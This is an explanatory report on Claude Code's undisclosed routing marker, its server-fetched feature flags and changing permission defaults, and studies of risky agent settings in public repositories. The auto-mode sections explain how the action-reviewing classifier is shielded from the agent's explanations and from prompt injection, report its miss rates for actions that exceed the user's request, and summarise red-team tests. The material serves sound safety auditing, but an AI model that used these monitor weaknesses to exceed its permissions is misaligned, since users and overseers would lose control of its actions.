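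Critics objected mainly to the marker being hidden, regardless of how much information it carried. LegitMichel777 called it "a fundamental violation of user trust". People give a coding agent access to their machines partly because they believe what the vendor tells them about it. Thereallo argues that if the vendor is willing to hide one signal in a sentence about the date, its other statements about privacy become harder to believe. Because the marker was undisclosed, the people affected could not object to it, and companies that had set up a gateway to control what their staff sent to Anthropic did not know to remove it.

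According to Agentpedia, the most popular Reddit thread on the subject received about 1,500 upvotes, but only 73% of votes were positive, and the top comment argued that ordinary software collects far more data.

Thereallo goes too far in saying that the function "mostly punishes" ordinary developers. Nobody has shown that Anthropic punished anyone because of the marker, and the code left the date sentence unchanged for most private gateways outside China. Some legitimate users would still have matched the code's checks, such as a developer in Europe trying DeepSeek's models.

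Thereallo wanted Anthropic to send the information in a documented field, which resellers could have removed. Schmalbach suggests a better compromise, in which Anthropic tells users that prompts may include information about routing but keeps its detection rules secret. This notice would have alerted some resellers, but those most likely to act on it could have found the marker anyway. It would also have let companies ask what the information was and decide whether to accept it.

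### Whether it was a "backdoor" or "spyware"

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. According to CBS News, the database said the program could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent, and told users to uninstall or upgrade the affected versions. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using Claude Code from 10 July, citing "back-door risks".

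A backdoor is a concealed way past a system's access controls. Penligent checked the marker for the usual features of a backdoor, such as a hidden login or a way to run commands from outside, and found none. The marker was therefore not a backdoor, because it sent out a little information without giving anyone access.

The database's more specific claims are partly right. A time zone is a clue to location, but the marker recorded only whether the computer was set to one of two zones, and people can set their computers to a zone they are not in. The marker contained nothing that identified a person. However, Thereallo's code shows that Claude Code put the date sentence in the same block of text as the user's email address, when Claude Code had that address. The address was in plain text and not part of the hidden signal, but the two could be sent together. The claim about consent is accurate,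 since Anthropic had not told users about the marker.

"Spyware" is closer, because the function secretly gathered information about users and put it in messages meant for the vendor. But the word normally refers to a program that collects passwords, files or private messages, and this function checked three narrow details for the minority of users with a custom address. Schmalbach confirmed the code but would not call it proven spyware, preferring "covert route fingerprinting". Thereallo wrote that it was "not a malicious feature". "Undisclosed tracking" is a fair description that stays within the evidence.

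Alibaba's ban adds little evidence for the stronger descriptions. In June, Anthropic had accused the company of the largest distillation campaign against Claude so far, and a source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal trouble if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. Alibaba therefore had good reason to stop its staff using Claude Code even if the program was safe.

Chow reports that Anthropic responded to the Chinese warning by saying that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code. That may be a fair point about its contracts, but Claude Code also ran the check for authorised customers elsewhere who had set a custom address, and Anthropic hadn't told them either.

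## Settings fetched from the vendor and defaults that change

Every copy of the affected Claude Code versions contained the undisclosed marker, so an auditor with one of those versions could find it. Functions controlled by feature flags are harder to audit because a value fetched from Anthropic's servers determines whether the code on the user's machine runs. Two machines with the same version and files can therefore behave differently.

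### How a fetched flag works

Claude Code fetches the current values of its flags from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic can give different accounts different values and can change them without releasing a new version, which it can't do with build-time flags. If no value arrives, Claude Code uses a default from its own code.

Medina's *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* describes two uses for these flags in Claude Code. In a gradual rollout, the vendor gives a new function to a growing share of users. In an A/B test, the vendor gives two groups different versions and compares the results.

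In September 2026, Anthropic's manual listed thirteen functions that were missing or worked differently when Claude Code did not fetch settings from Anthropic. One was the advisor tool, and another screened out MCP tools with faulty descriptions. Without that screening, Claude Code sent the faulty description to the model's server, which rejected the whole request. A user could therefore get an error that did not appear for a colleague with the same files whose copy had fetched the settings.

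The manual also named four environment variables that stop the fetch: `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, `DO_NOT_TRACK` and `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`. The last three look like privacy settings, so a user could easily set one without expecting it to affect permissions. Claude Code checks only whether `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` has a value, so even setting it to 0 turns telemetry off.

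Many companies use Claude through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Their sessions normally skip the fetch too, and Anthropic turns telemetry off by default on these services.

Anthropic has since changed several of these rules. Until 8 October, according to Anthropic's changelog, people with telemetry off got extra approval prompts when the agent worked with artifacts, the pages that Claude publishes for users to share. On 26 October, Claude Code's VS Code extension began to follow the editor's telemetry setting, so turning off telemetry in VS Code also stopped the extension from fetching Claude Code's flags. On 6 November, Anthropic added `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, which stops the fetch but leaves telemetry on.

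Claude Code can still download other settings when the flag fetch is off. Since 26 October, sessions on the main cloud services have loaded model settings from a signed file on an Anthropic website, unless the user turns this off. An organisation's administrator can also distribute managed settings through Anthropic's servers. Since 31 October, these have taken effect on Team and Enterprise accounts without an approval prompt.

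### Which permission mode a session starts in

When a user starts Claude Code in a terminal, it looks for a permission mode in the command-line flags, then in the settings files. If it finds none, it uses a built-in default. From 14 August 2026, that default was auto mode for Pro, Max and Team subscribers if Claude Code could fetch its feature flags. Otherwise, it was Manual mode.

Anthropic's September rules and Anthropic's November rules give these results for an up-to-date copy of Claude Code, when the user doesn't choose a mode with a flag:

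| Terminal session | Before 25 September 2026 | From 28 September 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Pro subscriber, no mode set | Auto | Auto |
| Pro subscriber, no mode set, telemetry disabled | Manual | Auto |
| Enterprise user, no mode set | Manual | Auto |
| Pro subscriber whose user file sets Manual | Manual | Manual |
| The same subscriber, in a project whose file sets `auto` | Auto | Auto |

In the last row, the project runs in auto mode even though the user chose Manual. Claude Code ignores the project file's `auto` setting, but it then uses the built-in default instead of the user's choice, and on a Pro plan that default is auto.

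An Enterprise user in the same project would have started in Manual before 28 September and in auto afterwards, although nobody had changed the project, the user's settings or the rule about ignoring `auto`.

Users who want Manual mode in such a project can choose it with a flag or in the project's local file. An administrator can set the starting mode in managed settings or disable auto mode.

Anthropic made auto the built-in default for the remaining terminal and VS Code sessions in two steps. On 25 September, it changed the default for people who had telemetry off or used Claude through another provider. On 28 September, it extended the change to every plan and provider. The current manual omits the 25 September change and lists auto as the earlier default only on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. An auditor who relied on the manual could therefore identify the wrong default for a session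 from 26 September.

On 29 September, Anthropic made headless runs start in auto mode if telemetry was off, and on 16 October it reversed the change. During those 17 days, headless runs that had fetched their flags started in Manual. Earlier in September, turning off telemetry had the opposite effect on a Pro subscriber's terminal session, moving it from auto to Manual. An administrator therefore could not have assumed that turning off telemetry would consistently make the agent either more or less cautious.

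The starting mode still depends on more than the version, the files and the plan. Anthropic can temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers, and new sessions then start in Manual. Sessions also start in Manual for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, unless someone chooses another mode.

Telemetry can still affect how auto mode works. Anthropic's servers now check the agent's actions in many sessions, and Claude Code normally runs its own check in the rest. Since 6 November, Claude Code has instead asked the user or denied the action when telemetry or feature flags are off, except on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry.

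### How auto mode works

In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions. Claude Code first applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It then usually lets the agent read any file and edit project files without further review. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text of files and web pages the agent had read. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and withheld the text so that a prompt injection in it could not reach the classifier. A separate check scanned that text and warned the agent about anything suspicious.

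The classifier worked in two stages. The first made a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second reasoned through the case before deciding whether to block it. The agent received the reason for each block and could try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code went back to prompting the user.

Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as permission for every shell command. Someone with such a rule may get more protection in auto mode than in Manual, where the rule would let commands run without review.

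Users can set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent not to push code to the shared repository. The classifier follows these instructions, but Claude Code doesn't save them as rules, and it may remove the message that contained the limit when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything the agent must never do.

### How reliable the classifier is

Anthropic's case for auto mode starts from how people respond to approval prompts. In its account of the original design, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of them, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve but only 3% of individual permission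 requests.

Many users had also weakened the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, and that about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed any shell command, or one nearly as broad. For these users, auto mode replaces very little human review.

Anthropic published these error rates for the first version of the classifier:

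| Test | Number of actions | Error rate after the quick decision | Error rate after both stages |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Harmless actions by Anthropic staff's agents, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

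Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. In August, Anthropic reported an experiment that tested how carefully people review actions. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

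The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. That could explain part of the gap, but it does not easily explain why they became less careful as the session went on. We would expect that decline if repeated prompts wear people down.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing.

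Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, wrote artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even in `bypassPermissions` mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to these attacks and says little about the classifier. In Codex's comparable Auto-review mode, 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but OpenAI had updated that mode by the time Anthropic published the figures.

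The March error rates also don't describe the current system. The first classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by September the default was Claude Sonnet 5, unless Anthropic selected another model from its servers. Anthropic has also added many actions to the list that the classifier blocks by default, and has loosened some rules. For example, before version 2.1.203 the classifier blocked any direct push to a project's main branch. Since version 2.1.211 it has allowed these pushes by default, subject to checks on their content.

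### From research preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview with version 2.1.83 in late March 2026, according to its *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that an administrator had to approve the mode first. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments.

Anthropic made auto mode easier to select in April and extended it to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. Two weeks later, it made auto mode available on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry to customers who set an environment variable (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.1.207, released on 10 July (Ishikawa, 2026), removed that requirement. Five weeks later, auto mode became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans.

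In about six months, auto mode went from a preview that administrators had to approve to the usual starting mode on every plan. Anthropic also changed its advice on isolation. By September, its manual listed auto mode as needing no isolation, although it still recommended a container as extra protection.

Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead. The change kept any starting mode that users had already set, and the first session to start in auto mode by default displays a notice. Users who miss the notice can still see the current mode in the status bar.

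Defaults matter because many people never change them. Anthropic had seen this earlier in the year, when it lowered the default effort level, which controls how long the model reasons. It announced the change inside the program and added reminders, but most users kept the lower setting.

### The April 2026 post-mortem

That effort level was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates and effects:

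| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the agent less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning after an hour without use | 26 March | 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Lower coding quality |

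Anthropic meant the second change to remove the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug also removed it on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions.

The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. It later ran a broader set of tests and removed the line after one showed a 3% drop in performance.

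The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not easily separate them from the normal variation in user feedback. It said that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified".

The reasoning bug was particularly hard to reproduce because Anthropic was running an unrelated server-side experiment on its own staff. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning had also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. The bug had already passed human and AI reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

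The effort level may not have returned to high on the same date for everyone. Anthropic's account gives 7 April, but the release notes reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94* list the change only for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise customers and don't mention Pro or Max subscribers.

Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the three changes to a fetched flag, and it fixed at least the second and third by releasing new versions. The post-mortem is therefore mainly evidence about changing defaults. Only the experiment on Anthropic's staff concerns remote control, and it shows that a server-side change can mislead the vendor's own engineers.

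### What outside evaluators can miss

An outside evaluator could have run a careful test in March or April without noticing any of these problems. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so tests of the model alone would have looked normal. A benchmark that started a new session for each task would have missed the problem with sessions left idle for an hour, and one that set the effort level explicitly would have missed the change to the default. Holding such settings constant makes results easier to reproduce, but those results may not match what ordinary users get.

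Evaluators often install a program in a new disposable container for each task. With Claude Code, every run could then be a first session after installation, when the fetched flags may not arrive in time. If the evaluator also turns off telemetry, Claude Code never fetches them. A test run without the fetched flags measures how Claude Code behaves with its built-in defaults, while most subscribers use it with the values Anthropic has chosen for them.

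Repeating the same tasks on different days would help, as would comparing a new installation with one that has already fetched its flags. A difference between the two installations would show that the version number alone did not account for the result, though not which flag caused it. Longer sessions with pauses would also be closer to how people work.

Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. An outside evaluator who can't see the flags can still contribute this kind of evidence.

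### What other agents show their users

OpenAI's Codex makes its local feature flags easy to inspect. The command `codex features list` shows every known flag, how mature each feature is and whether it is on, according to *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (Vaughan, 2026). Users can switch a flag permanently or for one session. An auditor could save the list with the results of a test. But the list covers settings on the user's machine, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also changes Codex's behaviour from its servers.

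Copilot's auto-approve function was likewise a named local setting. For programs with public source code, such as Codex and Gemini CLI, outsiders can also look for where the program requests values from a server, though they can't see the values sent to a particular account. For closed programs, such as Claude Code and Cursor, outsiders must rely on the vendor's documentation or reverse-engineer the program.

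Claude Code shows users some of this information. Its `/status` screen shows whether Anthropic's servers are set to check actions in auto mode, and another command prints the classifier's default rules. If Claude Code also listed every fetched flag and its current value, as Codex does for its local flags, users could see when a change by Anthropic had reached their machine.

### The case for remote switches

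Remote switches let a vendor release a new function to a small group first. If the function deletes files or blocks harmless work, it affects fewer people, and the vendor can fix it before releasing it to everyone. After the April post-mortem, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, longer trial periods and broader tests for changes that might make the agent less capable. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

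A vendor can also turn off a faulty function much faster than it can get every user to install an update. This matters especially for auto mode, because a serious fault in the classifier could let dangerous commands run on many machines at once. If Anthropic turns auto mode off, new sessions start in Manual and ask the user for approval again. Even a company that dislikes remote control might welcome a switch that can only make an agent more cautious.

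The same mechanism is harder to defend when it gives the agent more freedom, because an administrator who approved a version because it had approval prompts could lose those prompts without a new installation to review. Anthropic's managed settings let administrators guard against this for auto mode, but only if they know the option exists.

The vendor also can't use a remote switch to stop a fault until someone recognises it. Anthropic needed more than a week to trace the reasoning bug, and a gradual rollout can make a problem harder to spot because only a few people report it while the feature works for everyone else. Users who have stopped fetching flags avoid these unexpected changes, but they would also miss an emergency shutdown sent as a feature flag.

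## How often risky settings appear in public repositories

Outsiders can count the settings that people publish with their code, though they can't see the values that a vendor's servers send to a particular account. In September 2026, researchers at the software company Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University reported on the agent configuration in 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Among the 2,660 complete setups, 15.4% either let an outside package change without notice or approved a broad range of commands in advance. The researchers did not measure how often agents act on these settings.

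### How the researchers chose and checked repositories

The researchers started with 9,295 candidates and kept about a third. Their search favoured repositories that advertise their agent configuration. They excluded sparse repositories and those with only an instruction file, and tried to remove duplicates. Besides the 2,660 setups, they kept 511 skill collections. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and a collection is a set of skills published for other people to copy.

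The setups in this sample are therefore more elaborate than usual. Galster and colleagues studied established projects, which had at least two contributors and dated from before 2024. Of those that configured an agent, 90.6% had a context file, often with nothing else. Settings files, hooks and MCP servers each appeared in fewer than a fifth of the Claude Code projects. Probably fewer than 15.4% of all projects that use coding agents have the risks in the Red Hat study.

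The sample is also small. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they found about 141,000 matches for files in Claude Code's configuration folder alone.

The scanner applied fixed rules to each repository's files without running any of the project's code. It could report 31 categories of problem, and the researchers used six of them for their main results. Three of the six concern security. The others cover missing descriptions and formatting errors, which may stop a component from working properly but give the agent no extra permissions.

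A second program then derived the findings again from the same files, and in the corrected results, its output matched the scanner's on all but one of 2,485 findings. The researchers also used a language model to check whether findings made sense in context, and one researcher reviewed some by hand. Nobody systematically checked the files the scanner passed, so it is unclear how many problems it missed.

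### Unpinned packages and broad grants

| Finding | Share of the 2,660 setups |
| :-- | :-- |
| Unpinned MCP package | 9.8% |
| Skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 3.8% |
| Broad execution grant in a settings file | 2.5% |
| At least one of these three | 15.4% |
| At least one of all six categories | 17.9% |

Suppose a project's `.mcp.json` file configures the agent to start a database server from an npm package. If the file doesn't specify a version, the agent may download the newest one, so the program it starts can change with each release even though the file stays the same. Someone who stole the publisher's credentials, as an attacker did with Nx, could then run code on developers' machines without changing the project's repository.

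Pinning a package means naming an exact version, such as 2.3.1. This prevents the package from changing without notice but doesn't make version 2.3.1 safe. The package may also install others whose versions can still change, which the study did not examine.

Among the roughly 1,060 setups with MCP servers, 24.5% had at least one unpinned package. For a team deciding whether to check its own servers, this figure is more useful than the rate across all setups, many of which had no MCP servers and so could not have this problem.

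A broad execution grant is an allow rule that covers far more than one task needs. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` lets the agent run a project's tests with any options. `Bash(python *)` lets it run any Python program, including one it has just written, which can do almost anything the user can. If a prompt injection led the agent to write a harmful program, the agent could then run it without asking for approval.

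Some rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing `devbox run`, which runs commands inside a project's development environment, covers any command that follows it, including one that deletes the project's files. A broad rule may be deliberate, for example in a project whose agent runs only in a disposable container.

Broad approval in skills appeared in 5.1% of the setups that contain skills, compared with 3.7% of collections. The share of all setups was 3.8%, close to the figure for collections, but many of those setups contain no skills. Collections also had fewer problems overall, with 6.8% flagged in at least one of the six categories. That doesn't show that they are safer, because the study defines collections as having no settings files or MCP servers, so problems of those kinds can't appear in them.

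### The mistake about `find`

The command `find` searches for files, but some of its options delete the files it finds or run another program on them. The scanner therefore treated a rule that allows `find` with any options as a broad grant.

This was wrong for current versions of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a rule such as `Bash(find *)` does not approve uses of `find` that delete files, write files or run commands. Those uses still require approval in Manual mode. Claude Code already lets the agent run ordinary searches without asking, so the rule adds very little.

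The second program contained the same error, so both programs gave the same wrong results. Their agreement showed that the researchers had applied their rule consistently, but not that the rule described Claude Code correctly. After Anthropic's documentation revealed the error, the researchers removed 62 findings, which left 15 setups with none.

Anthropic added the exception in version 2.1.113, released on 17 April 2026, according to its changelog. Before then, the rule could let the agent delete files or run other programs through `find` without asking. The same line in the same file was therefore dangerous in version 2.1.112 but nearly harmless after the update. A scan of the repository alone doesn't show which version each developer uses.

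The correction was one of several steps that lowered the share of flagged setups:

| Rules applied | Setups flagged | Share |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| All 31 categories | 678 | 25.5% |
| The six selected categories | 503 | 18.9% |
| The same six, without the `find` error | 488 | 18.3% |
| The same six, after review in context | 475 | 17.9% |

Of the 203 setups that dropped out, 175 did so because the researchers limited the main count to six categories. They had good reason to leave some categories out. One rule flagged repositories whose instruction files for different agents didn't match, but a team may want different instructions for each agent, and only 29 of 71 such cases were upheld when reviewed in context. Another rule, meant to find ways a password or key could leak to the network, flagged six repositories, none of which had a confirmed leak. In one, the scanner had mistaken code that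 counted tokens, the units of text a model processes, for code that read an access token.

A rule outside the 31 categories checked for references to missing files and flagged 33.1% of setups. In a sample of 112 of these alerts, 42 were for files that the agent was supposed to create.

So a scan of the same setups could find problems in a third, a quarter or a sixth of them, depending on the rules. A reviewer who wants to compare two scans needs the exact rules used in each. The scanner's version number is not enough, because the published data came from two revisions of the scanner with the same number.

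### From a line in a file to an agent's behaviour

The study distinguishes three layers of evidence: a setting's declaration in a file, its interpretation by a tool and its use in a deployment. The researchers measured only declarations at scale.

For `Bash(python *)`, the evidence of the first layer is the line in a particular version of a project's settings file. Anyone can check that line, and a scanner can count thousands like it.

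The second layer depends on the version and on other settings. A deny rule elsewhere can override the line, and Claude Code ignores the line until the user has trusted the folder. Auto mode also suspends rules this broad, so the line may have no effect under the current default but a large effect in Manual mode. The researchers compared their rules with the documentation but caution that they haven't tested every permission pattern. They left `bypassPermissions` out of the main count because Claude Code now ignores it in project files.

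The third layer requires that someone opened the project with Claude Code and trusted it, and that the agent used the permission. The potential harm depends on the credentials on that machine and whether the agent ran in a container. A repository contains none of this information. The study also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a project with thousands of users. It therefore does not establish that 15.4% of projects are vulnerable, let alone that attackers have exploited them.

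### Why personal permission files look riskier

A survey by the security company UpGuard (2026) found broad grants far more often. UpGuard collected 18,470 copies of `settings.local.json`, the file that holds one person's permissions for one Claude Code project, from public GitHub repositories:

| Permission | Share of files |
| :-- | :-- |
| `find` with any options | 29.0% |
| Deleting files with `rm` | 22.2% |
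| Contacting any web address with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Sending code to a shared repository with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Running any Python program | 14.5% |
| Starting a shell, which can run any command | 2.6% |
| Any deny rule | 1.1% |

UpGuard's figure for Python alone (14.5%) is higher than the Red Hat study's figure for all broad execution grants (2.5%) mostly because the two teams counted different things. UpGuard examined only files in which Claude Code stores permissions, including the rules it saves when a user chooses "don't ask again". The Red Hat researchers counted every setup, whether or not it had a settings file. People also don't normally publish their local settings file, so UpGuard's sample is limited to those who did, perhaps by accident, and who may be less careful than others.

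The low figure for deny rules is less alarming because UpGuard's survey didn't cover user files or managed settings, where someone who wants to forbid a command everywhere would more naturally put the rule. Claude Code adds allow rules, by contrast, to the local file as people work.

UpGuard published its figures in January 2026, three months before Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats `find`. UpGuard's warning about the command was reasonable then, but anyone repeating the count now would make the same mistake as the Red Hat scanner.

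UpGuard's press release the following month, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), claimed more than the data support. The survey counted files, and one developer can have many. The permissions that appeared in about a fifth of files were for `rm`, `curl` and `git push`. These can do damage, but none of them gives an agent unrestricted access. Permissions for Python and for starting a shell come closer to unrestricted access, but they were less common.

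Even so, shared repositories probably understate how much freedom agents have, because a scan of them misses rules in people's user files and modes chosen with a flag. According to Anthropic's usage figures, which include both, about half of active command-line users had allowed nearly any shell command. Those figures come from a vendor arguing for a change to its product, but no outsider has comparable data.

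Local permission files can also expose secrets. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* explains that a developer who publishes a project on npm may publish this file too. Any password in an approved command is then published with it. According to SecurityBrief, a scan of about 46,500 npm packages found the file in 428, and 33 of those files, about one in thirteen, contained credentials. Fewer than one in a thousand of the packages scanned therefore exposed credentials this way.

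### Security rules that exist only as instructions

A project with no risky permissions may still lack the protection its developers think it has. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined security rules in 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the context file for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, which a developer could configure without writing code.

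A deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish" because Claude Code can recognise the command. No permission rule can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because that requires judging what counts as a secret. The two instructions look alike in the file, and Claude Code doesn't show the developer which one a permission rule could enforce.

The range is wide because it depends on what counts as a match. A language model first sorted the rules, which gave a share of 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample, and the estimate was 4.4% under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule. Yan's search for words such as "must" and "never" found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a set of files that an annotator read in full. The study left out hooks and automated checks, which a team may use to enforce rules that have no built-in control.

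Yan also found mistakes in the reference table of Claude Code's controls. One entry described a setting as restricting access to folders when it grants access to additional ones. Unlike the `find` error, this changed none of the results.

Instruction files also have more ordinary faults. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, checked 100 popular projects for six common problems and found at least one in 91. Most were quality problems, such as files of 200 lines or more, or style rules that another program already enforces. These faults don't give an agent more permissions, so the 91% is not comparable with the 15.4%. Contradictory instructions are the most relevant to security, because an agent may follow either one. A language model flagged these in 28 files, but manual review confirmed only 16.

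### What developers say they approve

Files also can't show how carefully people answer the approval prompts that remain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. It asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. That share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

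Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

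The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. However, it covers habits that leave no trace in a repository. Evidence of the third layer will probably be hard to get in many cases, because only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

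## Undocumented and little-known functions in older software supply chains

Hidden functions also cause problems in software without AI. The ESP32, a Bluetooth chip, had commands its maker had not documented. Log4j, a programming library, had a risky feature that was public, but many organisations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. The released packages of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, included malicious material that was missing from the public source repository. Each case points to a different remedy, and each remedy covers only some of the hidden settings in coding agents.

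### The ESP32's undocumented commands

In March 2025 the security company Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a chip that costs about €2 and connects household devices to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Its maker, Espressif, had sold a billion by 2023. Tarlogic said the backdoor could let attackers impersonate trusted devices and permanently infect phones, smart locks or medical equipment. On 9 March it replaced the word "backdoor" with "hidden feature". The researchers had presented the work at a conference without claiming a backdoor, according to All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway*, so the claim came from the press release.

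In Bluetooth, a controller runs the radio, and host software handles tasks such as pairing and encryption. The host sends commands to the controller. The Bluetooth standard defines most of these commands, but manufacturers can add their own. MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), the official vulnerability record, reports 29 hidden commands in the ESP32 chip. Some read or change the chip's memory, and others send low-level radio packets.

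Espressif (2025) replied on 10 March that these were debugging commands for developers and that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet. Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, gave the company's technical argument. On most devices, both layers run on the ESP32 as parts of one program that already has full control of the chip's memory and radio, so the hidden commands give it no new powers. To use them from outside, an attacker would first need another, more serious flaw.

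Jain acknowledges one exception, a less common arrangement called hosted mode, in which the ESP32 handles only communications for a separate computer and accepts every command that computer sends. An attacker who took over the computer, or had physical access to the connection, could use the hidden commands to change how the chip behaves.

Espressif saw no real threat but promised a fix. In May, its *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) announced that the company had disabled the debugging commands and documented all its other additions to the standard set. Those additions are now off by default when a separate computer controls the chip. Espressif made the changes in the software kit manufacturers use to build their products, so a smart lock is protected only if its manufacturer rebuilds its software and the owner installs the update.

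Coding agents are easier to repair than chips because vendors release new versions every few days and many copies update themselves. These frequent releases also make it harder to keep documentation complete. Espressif could publish a list of commands for a finished chip, but a list of Claude Code's options can be out of date within a week. Such a list would also omit the values fetched from the vendor's servers.

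### When an undocumented function is a vulnerability

Xeno Kovah, a researcher at the security firm Dark Mentor, objected to Tarlogic's first announcement. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) summarises his argument that manufacturer-specific commands are a standard feature of Bluetooth controllers. If the ESP32's commands made it insecure, millions of chips from Texas Instruments, Broadcom and others would be too. According to Privacy Guides' *Hidden Commands Discovered in Bluetooth Chip Used in a Billion Devices*, Kovah judges the commands by whether they violate a security model, the rules about who should be able to do what.

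The test separates the ESP32 from some industrial devices that look similar. MITRE's *TID-401*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to such devices, describes Sixnet equipment with six undocumented remote-management commands. Anyone who could reach the equipment could use them without logging in, even to run code. That plainly violates a security model, because strangers should not be able to take over the device. On an ordinary ESP32, only a program that already controls the chip can use its undocumented commands.

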